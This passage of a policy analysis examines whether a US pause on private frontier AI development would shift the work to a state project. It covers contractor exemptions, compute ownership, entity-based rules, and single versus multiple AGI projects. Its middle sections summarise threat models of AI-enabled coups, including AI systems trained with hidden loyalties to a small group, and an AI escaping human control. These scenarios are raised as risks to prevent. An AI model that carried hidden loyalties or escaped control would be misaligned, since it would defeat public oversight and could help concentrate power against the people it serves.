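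A contractor might argue that the government had authorised its work, but a company facing dissolution would want that authorisation written into the statute. So the amendment to watch for is a contractor exemption like the one in the 1968 ban on eavesdropping devices. Companies could then stop serving the public and continue much the same research under government contracts. Otherwise, a state project would have only its own employees and equipment.

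It is also hard to separate state laboratories from contractors. The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, but outside organisations run all but one. A limited liability company runs Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. An AI project there might count as the work of a private "person" even if the government owned all the chips.

### What a state project would need from the companies

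Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The estimate rests on a sample of known machines, but errors in the sample are unlikely to reverse such a steep trend. A government that wanted to train a frontier model alone would have to build, rent or seize data centres.

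During a pause, companies would still need their existing data centers to run the models they already sell. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the pause would free the chips that companies had set aside for training, and a state project could rent those if the law allowed it.

People are harder to move to a state project. Some current staff at AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI who said "we shouldn't be playing such games". They are unlikely to join a state project to build the same thing. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who would struggle to get a security clearance. Others might join for the pay, out of patriotism, or because a pause had left them nowhere else to do the work.

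The government would also have to pay the full cost of developing frontier models. Private customers now cover much of it, and a pause would stop them from paying for the next model. The four Pentagon awards of 2025 had combined ceilings of $800 million, far less than a leading developer spends in a year. Congress could provide much more, but it would have to vote for a state project soon after voting for a private pause. It did once fund a similar project with little debate, the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, but only a few of its leaders knew what the money was for.

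The Manhattan Project also relied on private industry. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and other companies ran the uranium plants in Tennessee. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI. It proposed funding AI, cloud and data-centre companies to do the work under contract, rather than a state takeover.

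The government could also compel companies to cooperate, as Hegseth threatened to do in the dispute with Anthropic. But it is easier to legally compel a company to deliver a product than to compel researchers, who could resign, to invent the next one.

Licensing private AI developers would shift less capability to the state than pausing their work would. Licensed companies keep their staff and customers, so a state project could take over little from them. Licensing would still give officials leverage when they ask a company for help with military work, because they could revoke its licence.

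### Rules aimed at companies as organisations

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose applying frontier rules to large AI companies rather than to individual models. The rules might cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, instead of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that computing thresholds go out of date quickly, and that some dangers come from what a company does internally before it releases anything.

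The proposal covers businesses, so a government laboratory would be exempt. Lawmakers could extend a spending test to public bodies by changing the definition. But a revenue test, like the one SB 53 uses to decide which developers have the most duties, would not cover a laboratory with no sales revenue.

The proposal would work better on contractors. A rule that covers the whole company also covers its engineers while they work on a classified contract, unless lawmakers exempt that work. The EU AI Act instead exempts systems by purpose, so it can cover a company's system but not a military version of it. A company might try to avoid a company-wide rule by moving its government work into a subsidiary, so the rule would have to count affiliated companies together, as SB 53's revenue test does.

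### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, note that a coup needs many people, and that soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI that could do their jobs would remove that protection, and the authors describe three ways this might happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others then adopt. A small group could keep for itself AI that is better than any human expert at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

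A pause that exempted the state would make the third more likely, because nobody outside the government would have comparable AI to defend themselves with. It could also make hidden loyalties harder to find. One company's frontier model can help examine another's, but inspectors of a single project may have to rely on tools from the people they are inspecting.

But the report treats the heads of AI companies as potential plotters, alongside heads of state and military officers. A private pause would make a takeover by a chief executive less likely, so its overall effect depends on which threat is larger. Sen. Bernie Sanders is concerned about the companies. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control.

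The report advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build protections against a coup into any project they set up. Its argument concerns AI systems that outperform top experts at the skills a coup requires, and no coup of this kind has happened. The argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how likely such a coup is.

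Who owns an AI matters much less if the danger is that it escapes control. An uncontrollable system poses the same threat whether a government laboratory or a company trains it. Exempting the state would defeat the purpose of a pause for anyone who supports one mainly to prevent loss of control.

### One state-led project or several private ones

Aschenbrenner thinks that start-ups can't protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that only the state can provide the necessary guards, vetting and isolated networks. He also prefers a chain of command under an elected president and the courts to a company whose chief executive answers mainly to a board. A single project would also have no domestic rivals, so it could stop for a safety problem without losing customers.

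In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a single national project, mainly because it would concentrate power. They weren't convinced that it would improve security, since it would be better protected but also a more tempting target. It would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China.

The atomic programme gives their doubts some support. Soviet spies worked inside Los Alamos during the war, despite its guards and fences. In December 1949 the plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air for a secret experiment. People living nearby learned of it only in 1986, so until then they could not, as voters, hold the programme to account for it.

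Competition between private companies allows some of the outside scrutiny that secrecy prevents. Customers can compare companies' models, and a researcher who resigns over safety can usually describe the problem in public. Someone who resigns from a classified project could go to prison for the same disclosure. But competition also pushes companies to release models early, so it is a poor substitute for a regulator. The government can get much of the security benefit of a merger while keeping the companies separate, by helping them protect their models or making that protection a condition of a licence.

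A treaty would deal with state projects more directly than a domestic ban, because its parties are governments. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the new department to pursue international agreements against superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes locating and monitoring existing AI chips. It lists police-state oppression among the dangers of advanced AI. Monitoring would help against that danger only if it also covered government-owned chips.

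### How far the surveillance cases carry over

Existing frontier models are like Clearview's database in that they are already built, so a pause on new training would not take away the copies that agencies use. The comparison works poorly for the next model, which needs new spending on chips and staff.

The lie-detector case probably understates the likelihood of displacement, because the police had little use for the tests that employers gave up. Frontier AI is general-purpose, so an agency that can use it for analysis, hacking and planning could use almost any capacity the companies gave up, within the limits of the state's money, staff and chips.

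Agencies that lack a capability buy it from companies, as their purchases from data brokers show. A private pause would also stop them from getting frontier AI this way, unless Congress exempted contractors.

Wiretapping may be the closest parallel, because the 1968 law both restricted private users and empowered the police. An AI law could do the same. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, companies could keep training new models, but the Energy Department could end up with a copy of the weights of every frontier model an American company builds.
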